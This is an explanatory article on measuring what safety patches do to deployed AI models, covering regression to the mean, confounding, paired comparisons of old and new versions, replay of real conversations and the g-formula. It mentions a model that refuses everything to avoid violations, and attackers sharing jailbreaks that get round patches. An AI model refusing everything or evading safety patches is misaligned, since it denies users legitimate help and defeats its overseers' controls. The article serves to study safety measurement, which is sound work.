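# Measuring what a safety patch did to one deployed AI model: the g-formula, N-of-1 designs and patches chosen in response to behaviour

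## Why does a fall in violations after a patch not show that the patch worked?

The epidemiologist James Robins devised the g-formula to estimate the effect of treatments that doctors keep adjusting as a patient's condition changes. Companies that run AI models for the public similarly watch how a model behaves, change it when it misbehaves and watch again. They often report afterwards that the misbehaviour became rarer, but a before-and-after figure does not show how much of the fall the change caused. Researchers in medicine and road safety learned why through their own mistakes.

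### The patching cycle

A product such as ChatGPT is several components working together. Its main component is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Filters check what users send and what the model answers, and can block either. A router decides which of several networks will answer a given message. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, had this form. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower "reasoning" model for harder ones and a router that picks between them. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so part of the system changed even in weeks when nobody announced a change.

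A patch here is any change that a developer makes to a deployed model's system prompt, filters, routing or weights to reduce a harmful behaviour. Some patches, such as a line in the system prompt or a filter threshold, are switchable, meaning that the developer can turn them on and off without retraining the model. A weight patch comes from further training and stays until the developer restores an earlier version. The usual measure for both kinds is the violation rate, the share of conversations in which a stated grader judges that the model broke the behaviour policy. The grader may be a panel of people but is more often another language model.

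OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the cycle in five steps: the company defines a type of harm, starts to measure it, has outside experts review the definitions, reduces the risk by retraining the model and changing the product around it, and then measures again and repeats where needed. OpenAI sometimes changes a model quickly in response to its behaviour. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In late April, it had reverted an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the updated model was overly agreeable.

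### Potential outcomes

Let $A=1$ when the patch is in place and $A=0$ when it is not. $L$ is the recorded state the developer uses to choose $A$, such as last week's violation rate, the level of an alarm or the mix of traffic. $Y$ is the outcome, usually the violation rate over the following period. Where order matters, a subscript gives the week, so in week $t$ the developer reads $L_t$, sets $A_t$ and then observes $Y_t$.

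Causal inference defines a treatment's effect by comparing potential outcomes, the outcomes that would occur with and without the treatment. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Robins and Miguel Hernán use the example of Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the transplant, his two potential outcomes differ, so the transplant had an effect on him. The effect of a patch in a given week is the difference between $Y^{a=1}$, the violation rate that week would have with the patch, and $Y^{a=0}$, the rate it would have without the patch. Only one of these outcomes happens, so individual effects cannot in general be worked out from data.

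A before-and-after comparison fills the gap with the previous week. If the patch arrives in week $t$, the observed change splits into two parts:

$$Y_t - Y_{t-1} = \left(Y_t^{a=1} - Y_t^{a=0}\right) + \left(Y_t^{a=0} - Y_{t-1}\right)$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the patch, and the right-hand bracket is the change that would have happened in the new week without it. Reporting the total change as the patch's effect assumes that the right-hand bracket is zero, and there are several ordinary reasons why it might not be.

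### OpenAI's update of October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, retrained to respond better to people in distress. In results published on October 27, OpenAI estimated that the update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% in real use, for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania and similar conditions. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader scored the new version 92% compliant and the previous GPT-5 27%. Clinicians who compared answers to hard conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new version than from GPT-4o (n=677).

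When compliance rose from 27% to 92%, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. The same update is therefore associated with a reduction of 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the comparison.

The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the production estimate and the test set compare it with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15. The clinicians' 39% therefore combines the effect of the October patch with any changes between GPT-4o and the August GPT-5. The patch's own effect could be smaller or larger than 39%, depending on whether the August model did better or worse than GPT-4o in these conversations. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

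The way OpenAI chose its test questions handicaps the old model. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that it built the test set around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and ran the August model on it retrospectively. If two models each failed in 10% of conversations, independently of each other, a test made up entirely of the old model's failures would score the old model at 0% and the new one at 90%, though neither is better. The distortion in the real test must be milder, since OpenAI's models presumably share many failures and the August version scored 27%, but it is hard to say how much milder. Of the addendum's thirteen categories of disallowed content, the two with newly written tests gained by far the most. Mental health went from 0.273 to 0.926 and emotional reliance on the chatbot from 0.507 to 0.976, while none of the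 eleven older categories moved by more than 0.13. Either an update aimed at those two areas or a pair of tests newly built from failures would produce this pattern. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

The production estimate comes closest to what a user or a regulator would want to know, but OpenAI does not say whether it compared two periods or ran both versions on the same recent conversations. If it compared periods, several other changes could have contributed to the fall. In early September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model. By the end of the month the company was testing this message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).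 OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* also list parental controls on September 29 and a switch of all signed-out users to GPT-5 Instant on October 22, which changed whose conversations that model was answering. The August baseline came soon after an update that made GPT-5's personality warmer, following user complaints that it was too reserved. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the estimated fall was also 65%, OpenAI credits "additional safeguards and the improved model" together.

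The routing changed on the same day as the weights. From October 3, the router sent sensitive conversations to the new GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model because, OpenAI said, Instant now handled them just as well. If so, conversations that the router had already been diverting got about equally good answers before and after the change. The fall in violations that users met could therefore be smaller than the difference between the old Instant and the new one, so it matters which of the two the 65% refers to.

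These problems are worse when violations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a slight change in how it detects them can shift the result. It cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. The measurements are still good evidence that the update had some effect, because they all point the same way and some of the gaps are large, but the size of that effect in real use remains uncertain.

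### Regression to the mean

A developer who patches in response to bad weeks should expect better ones to follow, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the model and its users never change, and a grader checks the same number of conversations every week. The number of violations it finds follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 50, the standard description of counts of rare and independent events. The standard deviation is the square root of 50, about 7, so roughly two weeks in three have between 43 and 57 violations. The developer patches after any week with at least 60, which happens about one week in eleven.

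How bad is the average week that sets off a patch? For a Poisson count $X$ with mean 50,

$$E[X \mid X \geq 60] = 50 \times \frac{P(X \geq 59)}{P(X \geq 60)} \approx 50 \times \frac{0.116}{0.092} \approx 63$$

If the patch is useless, the expected count for the following week is still 50, so violations fall from about 63 to about 50, an apparent improvement of 21%. A patch that really removes a fifth of violations will seem to remove 37%, because the count drops from 63 to 40. Even a mildly harmful patch that raises the mean to 55 will be followed by a fall of 13%. The apparent improvement is larger if the developer waits for a worse week before patching. With a threshold of 70, the average triggering week has 72 violations, and a useless patch seems to remove 31% of them.

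Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The idea goes back to Francis Galton. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts his finding that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves. An extreme measurement usually reflects both a real difference and luck, and because the luck does not carry over, the next measurement tends to be closer to the average.

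Regression to the mean can have a large effect in practice. Local authorities tend to put speed cameras where there have recently been many accidents. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (PhysOrg, 2008) reports that Linda Mountain of the University of Liverpool found a 50% fall in accidents at camera sites on a simple before-and-after count, but a 19% fall after she allowed for regression to the mean. Her correction relied on a statistical model that predicts the number of accidents at a site from its road type and traffic, and fitting such a model requires data from other roads.

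*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a programme in Camden, New Jersey, that sent nurses and social workers to patients with very frequent hospital stays. Researchers randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. In the programme group, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell just as steeply in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the controls. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61), which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with one near 38 points.

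Finkelstein and colleagues also compared the six months after enrolment with an earlier baseline, 12 to 18 months before enrolment. For the same patients in the same programme, changing the baseline turned the fall of 38 points into a rise of 29. Finkelstein told MIT News that health care interventions begin, almost by definition, when health is unusually poor or costs are unusually high. Safety patches likewise begin, almost by definition, when a model's behaviour is unusually bad.

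A longer baseline reduces the spurious improvement but doesn't remove it. In the Poisson example, averaging the triggering week with three ordinary weeks gives a "before" figure of about 53, and the spurious improvement shrinks from 21% to 6%. For a deployed model, though, a long baseline soon includes periods with older patches and a different product. Four weeks before October 3, 2025, for example, OpenAI had only just announced the new routing.

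### Confounding by indication

Instead of using before-and-after figures, a developer might compare weeks that had a patch with weeks that did not. Confounding distorts this comparison, as it does any comparison where another variable is related to both the treatment and the outcome. The kind that matters most here is what drug researchers call confounding by indication, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines as arising when the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome.

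Doctors are more likely to prescribe the painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, for example, to patients who have risk factors for gastrointestinal bleeding. Those patients bleed more often even without the drug, so medical records can link the drug to the bleeding that the doctor was worried about, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* gives another example, from a preliminary analysis of a Finnish cohort, in which men taking diuretics had 2.61 times the hazard of dying of prostate cancer that non-users had. The association was strongest, at 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less. If the drug were causing the deaths, larger amounts would be expected to do more harm, so the pattern suggests that the association came from something about the men who had recently been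 given it. Studies of intensive care have the same problem, because sicker patients get different treatment. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated such studies to learn how easily they would make a treatment look useless or harmful.

The counterpart in patching is a filter that the developer switches on when trouble is under way. Say that in some weeks a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safety training, is circulating among users. Call those weeks $L=1$ and the quiet ones $L=0$. The filter removes a fifth of violations in either kind of week, and the developer uses it mostly when a jailbreak is about. The numbers are invented:

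| | Quiet weeks ($L=0$) | Jailbreak weeks ($L=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with the filter off | 72 | 4 |
| Weeks with the filter on | 8 | 16 |
| Violations per week, filter off | 50 | 250 |
| Violations per week, filter on | 40 | 200 |

Over all 100 weeks, violations averaged about 147 in weeks with the filter on and about 61 in weeks with it off. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the filter more than doubles violations. The comparison within each column shows the filter's actual effect, because it is between weeks in the same state. It is possible only because the developer recorded whether a jailbreak was circulating and because the filter happened to be off in four of the jailbreak weeks.

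Patching when violations are high can make a patch look better or worse than it is. If the high count was bad luck, it would have fallen anyway, and a before-and-after comparison credits the patch with the fall. If the count was high for a reason that persists into the patched weeks, comparing those weeks with unpatched ones makes the patch look worse than it is. In the Poisson example nothing persisted from one week to the next, so comparing patched with unpatched weeks would have given the right answer, 50 against 50. Real violation rates surely reflect both luck and lasting causes, in proportions that the developer does not know.

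The Camden researchers could compare their results with 401 patients in a control group, and the road engineers could use similar roads. A developer has no such comparison unless it withholds a patch from a random part of its users. There is only one model, so in the week when ChatGPT gets a patch, no second ChatGPT with the same users goes without it. The patch's effect is also hard to isolate because each patch depends on the model's earlier behaviour, which previous patches have already altered.

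## Which effect is meant, and can it be measured by running the old and new versions side by side?

A developer can keep the version that a patch replaced and ask both versions the same questions. This comparison may or may not show what the patch did, depending on which of three effects the developer wants to measure.

### Three effects of one patch

The fixed-prompt effect is the change in the model's answers to a set of prompts that stays the same. A prompt here means everything the model receives before it answers, including any earlier turns of the conversation. Let $V^{a}(x)$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $x$ breaks the policy and 0 if it does not, where $a$ is again 1 with the patch and 0 without it. For prompts from a fixed collection $P$,

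$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = E_{x \sim P}\left[V^{1}(x) - V^{0}(x)\right]$$

The average runs over the prompts and over the randomness in the model's answers.

The live effect is the change in the violation rate in real use, where people react to the patch. Someone whose request the model refuses may rephrase it or give up, and attackers look for new jailbreaks. Write $P_t^{a}$ for the mix of prompts that users would send in week $t$ with or without the patch. If each prompt stands for one conversation, the violation rate is $Y_t^{a} = E_{x \sim P_t^{a}}[V^{a}(x)]$, and

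$$\Delta_{\text{live}} = E\left[Y_t^{1} - Y_t^{0}\right]$$

The rule effect compares whole ways of patching. A dynamic regime is a rule that sets the treatment from what the developer has observed so far, such as "switch the filter on when the alarm is high". For two such rules $g$ and $g'$, followed for $T$ weeks,

$$\Delta_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E\left[Y_t^{g} - Y_t^{g'}\right]$$

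These effects can differ greatly in size. In the earlier Poisson example, which averages 50 violations a week, a filter that would stop 20 of them has a fixed-prompt effect of −20 a week. If users rephrase the blocked requests and 12 get through, its live effect is −8. If the developer uses the filter only in the week after a count of 60 or more, it is on in about one week in twelve, so the rule prevents only about 0.7 violations a week compared with never using the filter.

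### What a copy makes possible

We can observe only one of the two potential outcomes for Zeus, the transplant patient, but a model's weights are stored in a file, so we can give the same prompt to both the patched and unpatched versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to get another sample. A tester can ask a language model the same question any number of times, starting afresh each time.

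For the fixed-prompt effect, the developer can observe both potential outcomes by sending every prompt to both versions. Nothing about a prompt can then influence which version answers it, so there is no confounding to remove and no need for the g-formula. The developer needs to have kept the old weights, system prompt, filters and router settings, since all of them affect the answers.

A paired comparison has five steps:

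1. Draw $N$ prompts at random from the collection of interest, without looking at how either version answers them.
2. Run both versions $K$ times on every prompt, with the same settings and a fresh start each time.
3. Remove anything that shows which version wrote an answer, shuffle the answers and give them all to the same grader.
4. For each prompt $i$, subtract the old version's share of violating answers from the new version's share. Call the difference $d_i$.
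5. Average the differences and compute the standard error:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i, \qquad SE = \frac{SD(d_i)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below $\bar{d}$ to 1.96 above it. Pairing helps because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a violation, whichever version answers, and the subtraction removes that difference. Wang splits the remaining noise into two parts, which for this comparison gives

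$$SE^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

The first term reflects how much the patch's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts will reduce its contribution. The second reflects how much the answers vary from run to run, and either more prompts or more runs will reduce its contribution. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired test can tell them apart. With pairing and repeated runs, 2 to 4 points are enough.

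*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds the useful check of comparing a model with itself, where any difference is noise. It also argues that a grader's biases cancel as long as they are the same for both versions. This is only partly true if the grader makes mistakes. If it flags a share $s$ of real violations and a share $f$ of harmless answers, a true rate $v$ is measured as $f + (s-f)v$. The false alarms cancel in the subtraction, but the measured difference is only $s-f$ times the true one. Percentage reductions are distorted more when violations are rare. If the true rate halves from 0.10% to 0.05% and the grader wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless answers, the measured rate falls from about 0.15% to 0.10%, a reduction of about a third rather than a half.

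The result of a side-by-side comparison can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. When it reasoned first, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse as the harmful share grew. For a product like GPT-5, which answers both with and without reasoning, a comparison in only one mode may therefore miss effects in the other.

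### Published comparisons

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tested a patch made of 50 "virtual tokens", learned lists of numbers that the model receives before every prompt. They trained this prefix to make a model answer more like a safer one. The model's weights do not change, so the patch can be switched on and off. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the patch cut the toxicity rate from 85.8% to 23.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, went from 66.0% to 65.9%.

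The toxic rate is the share of prompts that draw at least one toxic answer in several attempts, so it is not a violation rate in the sense used here, and it rises with the number of attempts. The figures above come from five answers to each of 120 prompts. With 25 answers per prompt, the rate fell from 98.3% to 45.8%. The patch therefore reduced the toxic rate by 73% when measured with five answers per prompt and by 53% when measured with 25.

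One of Arif and colleagues' baselines, the plain instruction "Generate safe responses," has a related problem. The paper reports the same toxic rate for it, 89.1%, in both the five-answer and the 25-answer results. The figure most likely comes from the five-answer run, in which case the instruction did not help, because the bare model's rate there was 85.8%. The instruction seems to help slightly in the 25-answer results because the bare model's rate there was 98.3%.

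The paper gives no standard error for the prefix's effect, but the published rates put limits on it. Before the patch, 103 of the 120 prompts drew a toxic answer, and afterwards 28 did. However much those two sets of prompts overlap, the standard error must lie between 4.4 and 6.6 points, so chance cannot explain a fall of 62.5 points. The patch also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a reference model predicts the text, rose from 8.20 to 13.87.

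All 120 prompts came from a collection of text openings known to provoke toxic continuations, and the prefix was trained on other prompts from the same collection. On a different set of provocative prompts, again with 25 answers each, the toxic rate fell from 80.8% to 17.5%. The effect is therefore not limited to one collection, though neither set resembles ordinary traffic.

A paired test should also include harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything never breaks the policy. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the same models with and without a small, removable change to their weights that requires no training. It used 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, misuse in hacking, needless refusals and general ability. Across eight Llama models that others had fine-tuned, the safety score rose by about 8.5 points on average, with little change in needless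 refusals or general ability. The trade-off between safety and those two measures was sharper on Qwen models.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update, announced in May, that helps ChatGPT detect warning signs spread over a long conversation or several separate ones. To link separate conversations, a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier ones. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

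OpenAI does not report the starting rates, the number of test conversations, or whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the old version answered safely 40% of the time, a 50% improvement would bring it to 60% if relative, or to 90% if in percentage points. Failures would fall by a third in the first case and by five-sixths in the second. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the old version must have answered safely in at most two-thirds of the self-harm conversations if the improvement is relative, and in at most half if it is in percentage points. Like the October test set, these conversations were deliberately difficult and do not represent everyday use.

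Violations are rare on ordinary prompts, which gives developers a practical reason to test on difficult ones. Suppose a patch lowers violations from 50 to 40 per 100,000 conversations. If each version answered each prompt once, and pairing the answers barely reduced the standard error, the developer would need about 350,000 ordinary prompts for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

### Replaying real conversations

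A company with enough traffic can collect samples of that size. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut conversations off after a randomly chosen user message, had the next model write the reply and graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they measured the same rates in production. They studied new models rather than single patches, but the method would be the same for a patch.

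When a rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. One failure was for sexual content, where replay predicted that moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would cut violations from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 answers, but in production they rose from 53.0 to 88.7. When Williams and colleagues later compared GPT-5.2 with its successor, GPT-5.2's own replayed rate was 100.3, apparently because the conversations now came from GPT-5.2's users. If so, the same model's violation rate was well over twice as high on the more recent conversations. Imperfections in the replay system may account for some of that gap, since they caused most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

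Old conversations can mislead because they contain the old version's answers, and a model's earlier answers are part of the prompt for its next one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the users' messages from 2,973 conversations but replaced the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged". The average task score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, replacing just one of its earlier answers could improve the final result.

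Li and colleagues define these effects to exclude any later adaptation by the user, because the recorded user's messages stay the same. A recorded message such as "shorten the second one" makes no sense if the new version's answer has no second item. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying a single turn. In preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, so leaving out the user's adaptation may make little difference for the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

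Users also change what they ask. The live effect splits into a part that replay can measure and a part that it misses:

$$\Delta_{\text{live}} = \underbrace{E_{P_t^0}[V^1] - E_{P_t^0}[V^0]}_{\text{same prompts, new version}} + \underbrace{E_{P_t^1}[V^1] - E_{P_t^0}[V^1]}_{\text{new version, changed prompts}}$$

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured both parts in an experiment on image generation. It randomly assigned 1,893 people to different image models and asked them to reproduce a picture in ten attempts. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than people using the older DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. Replaying the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 improved similarity by only 0.0084, about half as much. The rest of the gain came from DALL-E 3 users writing better prompts for that model.

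In that experiment, adaptation added to the improvement. With a safety patch, adaptation may reduce it, because the people who adapt most will include those trying to get round the patch. Logs from before the patch contain no attacks designed to defeat it, so replay will tend to make the patch look better against attackers than it is. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it noted that live measurements can capture shifts in user behaviour.

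Simulated users are a possible substitute. OpenAI used them to test GPT-5.5 Instant on mental health, letting each conversation develop in response to the model's answers. But simulated users are not yet close to real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 31 simulated users, compared with 451 human participants, were too cooperative and made AI agents look more successful than they were. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. An overly cooperative simulator seems a particularly poor substitute for a determined attacker.

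### What copying leaves unsolved

For the fixed-prompt effect, a developer who has kept the old version has no missing outcome to estimate. This also solves one of the problems in the previous section. The developer can run the prompts from a jailbreak week through the model with and without the filter, and so separate the filter's effect on those prompts from the harm the jailbreak was doing anyway.

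Running the two versions side by side cannot alone measure the live effect, because the developer never sees $P_t^0$, the prompts people would have sent that week if the patch had not existed. The developer records only $P_t^1$, the prompts people send to the patched model, and can run the old version on those too. Prompts from the week before are a reasonable substitute only if nothing else changed, and every before-and-after figure relies on that assumption. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the lifetime of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts during those periods complicate the comparison. The rise from 53.0 to 88.7 in production therefore does not measure GPT-5.2's live effect either.

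A side-by-side run leaves more unknown about the rule effect. If the two rules only switch an existing filter on and off, both versions of the product exist, but each week's decision affects what users and attackers do next, and their behaviour affects the following decision. If the rules involve making new patches, the other rule might have led the developer to train a version that was never built and so can't be run. To estimate either effect, the developer needs assumptions about how people would have behaved, or a live trial that gives the patch to some users at random.

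### One unit or millions

The sample size for a patch is the number of units that could have received the patch or gone without it separately from the others. In a paired comparison, the unit is the prompt, and $N$ can reach hundreds of thousands. In a trial that randomly assigns the patch to users, the unit is the user. When a developer gives the patch to everyone at once, the unit is the whole service, so $N$ is one even if the service has hundreds of millions of users, as ChatGPT does.

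Counting smaller units than these makes a result look more certain than it is. Kaplan's test of whether a model accepts human oversight has 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six wordings each. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats the test as having 30 independent units. Jahani and colleagues likewise computed standard errors by participant, although the participants wrote more than 18,000 prompts. The same caution applies to several conversations with one user in a chatbot's logs.

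The mistake is most serious when the whole service changes at once. Suppose a developer grades a million conversations a week and finds 50 violations per 100,000. If the conversations were independent, the standard error would be only about 2 per 100,000. But everyone using the service that week is exposed to the same news and circulating jailbreaks. If these make the underlying rate vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000, the difference between one week before the patch and one week after has a standard error of at least 14 per 100,000, however many conversations the developer grades. Only adding more weeks, with and without the patch, can reduce this error.

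Even dividing the service by user does not always give independent units, because attackers share jailbreaks. An attack developed against the patched version may reach people who have the unpatched one. For a rule that governs the whole service, the unit is the service's entire history under that rule, and a developer observes only one such history. Any estimate of the rule's effect must then come from comparing weeks within that history, and the patches in force each week depended on what had happened before.

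## How does the g-formula handle treatments that depend on earlier outcomes?

Robins came to this problem through the health of factory workers. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that he helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases, where people regularly asked him whether it was "more probable than not" that chemicals at work had caused a worker's illness or death. Most biostatisticians at the time held that only randomised trials could settle this question, but nobody could ethically assign workers at random to a suspected poison.

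### The healthy worker problem

Comparing workers who had a lot of exposure to a workplace chemical with workers who had little makes the chemical look safer than it is. Workers who fall ill tend to leave, which ends their exposure, so the workers with the highest total exposure are the ones who stayed well enough to keep working. Adjusting for who has left does not solve the problem. If the chemical makes people ill and illness makes them leave, leaving is partly a result of exposure, and a comparison that holds it fixed misses some of the harm.

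Whether someone is still employed is a time-varying confounder, a variable that changes over time and affects both later treatment and later outcomes. Earlier treatment also affects employment, and epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback. The same feedback occurs in patching, where a high alarm makes the developer more likely to patch and an earlier patch makes a high alarm less likely.

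Robins published his solution in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. He treated the workers' records as if they came from a double-blind randomised trial whose data were missing each person's assigned treatment. When he reanalysed deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic had raised mortality from lung cancer and from all causes. Standard methods had detected neither effect.

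### Assumptions and derivation

The simplest case with feedback has two treatment decisions. Let $A_0$ be 1 if a patch is on during day one, and let $L$ be 1 if the alarm is high at the end of that day. Let $A_1$ be 1 if the patch is on during day two, and let $Y$ be the number of violations per 10,000 conversations on day two. A two-day block has four potential outcomes, $Y^{a_0,a_1}$, one for each way of setting the patch on the two days. The aim is to find the average of each from records of what the developer actually did.

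*Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data* (Gill and Robins, 2001) gives the three assumptions that make this possible. One of these, consistency, means that if a block received the sequence $a_0,a_1$, its recorded outcome is $Y^{a_0,a_1}$. This requires that "patch on" means the same thing every time, and that one block's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

Positivity means that every treatment choice being compared had some chance of occurring under each history that can arise. If the developer always patches after a high alarm, the records contain no unpatched day after a high alarm, so we cannot learn from them what such a day would look like.

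Sequential exchangeability, also called no unmeasured confounding, means that each treatment choice is independent of the potential outcomes, given the recorded history. For two days,

$$Y^{a_0,a_1} \perp A_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y^{a_0,a_1} \perp A_1 \mid A_0=a_0,\ L=l$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". A doctor who prescribes on the strength of something missing from the file breaks this assumption, as does an engineer who patches because of something missing from the log. No analysis of the recorded data can confirm that it holds.

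The formula follows in four lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y^{a_0,a_1}] &= E[Y^{a_0,a_1} \mid A_0=a_0] \\
&= \sum_l E[Y^{a_0,a_1} \mid A_0=a_0, L=l]\;P(L=l \mid A_0=a_0) \\
&= \sum_l E[Y^{a_0,a_1} \mid A_0=a_0, L=l, A_1=a_1]\;P(L=l \mid A_0=a_0) \\
&= \sum_l E[Y \mid A_0=a_0, L=l, A_1=a_1]\;P(L=l \mid A_0=a_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses exchangeability on day one, which means that blocks that got $a_0$ are no different, on average, from the rest. The second splits those blocks by their alarm and averages over the two groups. The third uses exchangeability on day two among blocks with the same day-one treatment and alarm, and positivity guarantees that such blocks exist. Consistency gives the last line, which contains only quantities the developer can observe.

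The developer takes the average outcome for each alarm level under the imposed treatments, then weights it by how often that alarm level follows $a_0$. In the real records the alarm influenced the day-two patch, but the imposed sequence fixes that patch whatever the alarm level, so the formula leaves out how often the developer chose each treatment.

Exchangeability needs to hold only for the final outcome, not for the alarm. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe an example that Robins used in 1987, a study of formaldehyde and mortality in rubber workers. People with sensitive eyes could choose a job without formaldehyde when hired, and sensitive eyes also led some people to quit later. Early exposure and later employment therefore shared an unrecorded cause. Because sensitive eyes were unrelated to the risk of dying, the g-formula still gave the right answer for mortality.

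### A worked example

Suppose a developer watches one model over 800 two-day blocks. The numbers are invented, and the blocks are independent, as if each were a separate patient. The patch is switchable, and a coin toss puts it on for day one in half of the blocks. A high alarm follows with probability 0.6 if the patch was off and 0.2 if it was on. On day two, the developer uses the patch with probability 0.75 after a high alarm and 0.25 otherwise. Mean violations on day two are 10 per 10,000 conversations, plus 20 if the alarm was high, minus 5 if the day-two patch is on. If every proportion comes out exactly as expected, the records look like this:

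| Day-one patch | Alarm | Day-two patch | Blocks | Mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | High | On | 180 | 25 |
| Off | High | Off | 60 | 30 |
| Off | Low | On | 40 | 5 |
| Off | Low | Off | 120 | 10 |
| On | High | On | 60 | 25 |
| On | High | Off | 20 | 30 |
| On | Low | On | 80 | 5 |
| On | Low | Off | 240 | 10 |

With the patch on for both days, 80 of the 400 blocks patched on day one had a high alarm, so

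$$E[Y^{1,1}] = 25 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.8 = 9$$

With the patch off for both days, 240 of the 400 unpatched blocks had a high alarm, so

$$E[Y^{0,0}] = 30 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.4 = 22$$

Always patching therefore prevents 13 violations per 10,000 conversations compared with never patching. Five of these come directly from the day-two patch. The other eight come from the day-one patch, which lowers the probability of a high alarm by 0.4, and a high alarm is associated with 20 more violations per 10,000 conversations.

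The 140 blocks patched on both days averaged 13.6 violations, and the 180 patched on neither day averaged 16.7, a raw difference of only −3.1. The groups differ in their alarms because the alarm influenced which blocks were patched on day two. Among blocks patched on both days, 43% had a high alarm, although only 20% of blocks would have had one if the developer had always patched. Among those never patched, 33% had one, although 60% of blocks would have if the developer had never patched.

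A regression that adjusts for the alarm goes wrong in another way. Violations in the table depend only on the alarm and the day-two patch, so the regression gives the day-one patch a coefficient of zero and the day-two patch a coefficient of −5. Their sum suggests that always patching prevents five violations. This misses the eight violations that the day-one patch prevented by keeping the alarm low, because the regression compares blocks with the same alarm. Zivich, Ross and colleagues (2023) explain in *Empirical sandwich variance estimator for iterated conditional expectation g-computation* that adjusting for such a variable blocks part of the earlier treatment's effect, but omitting it leaves the later treatment confounded.

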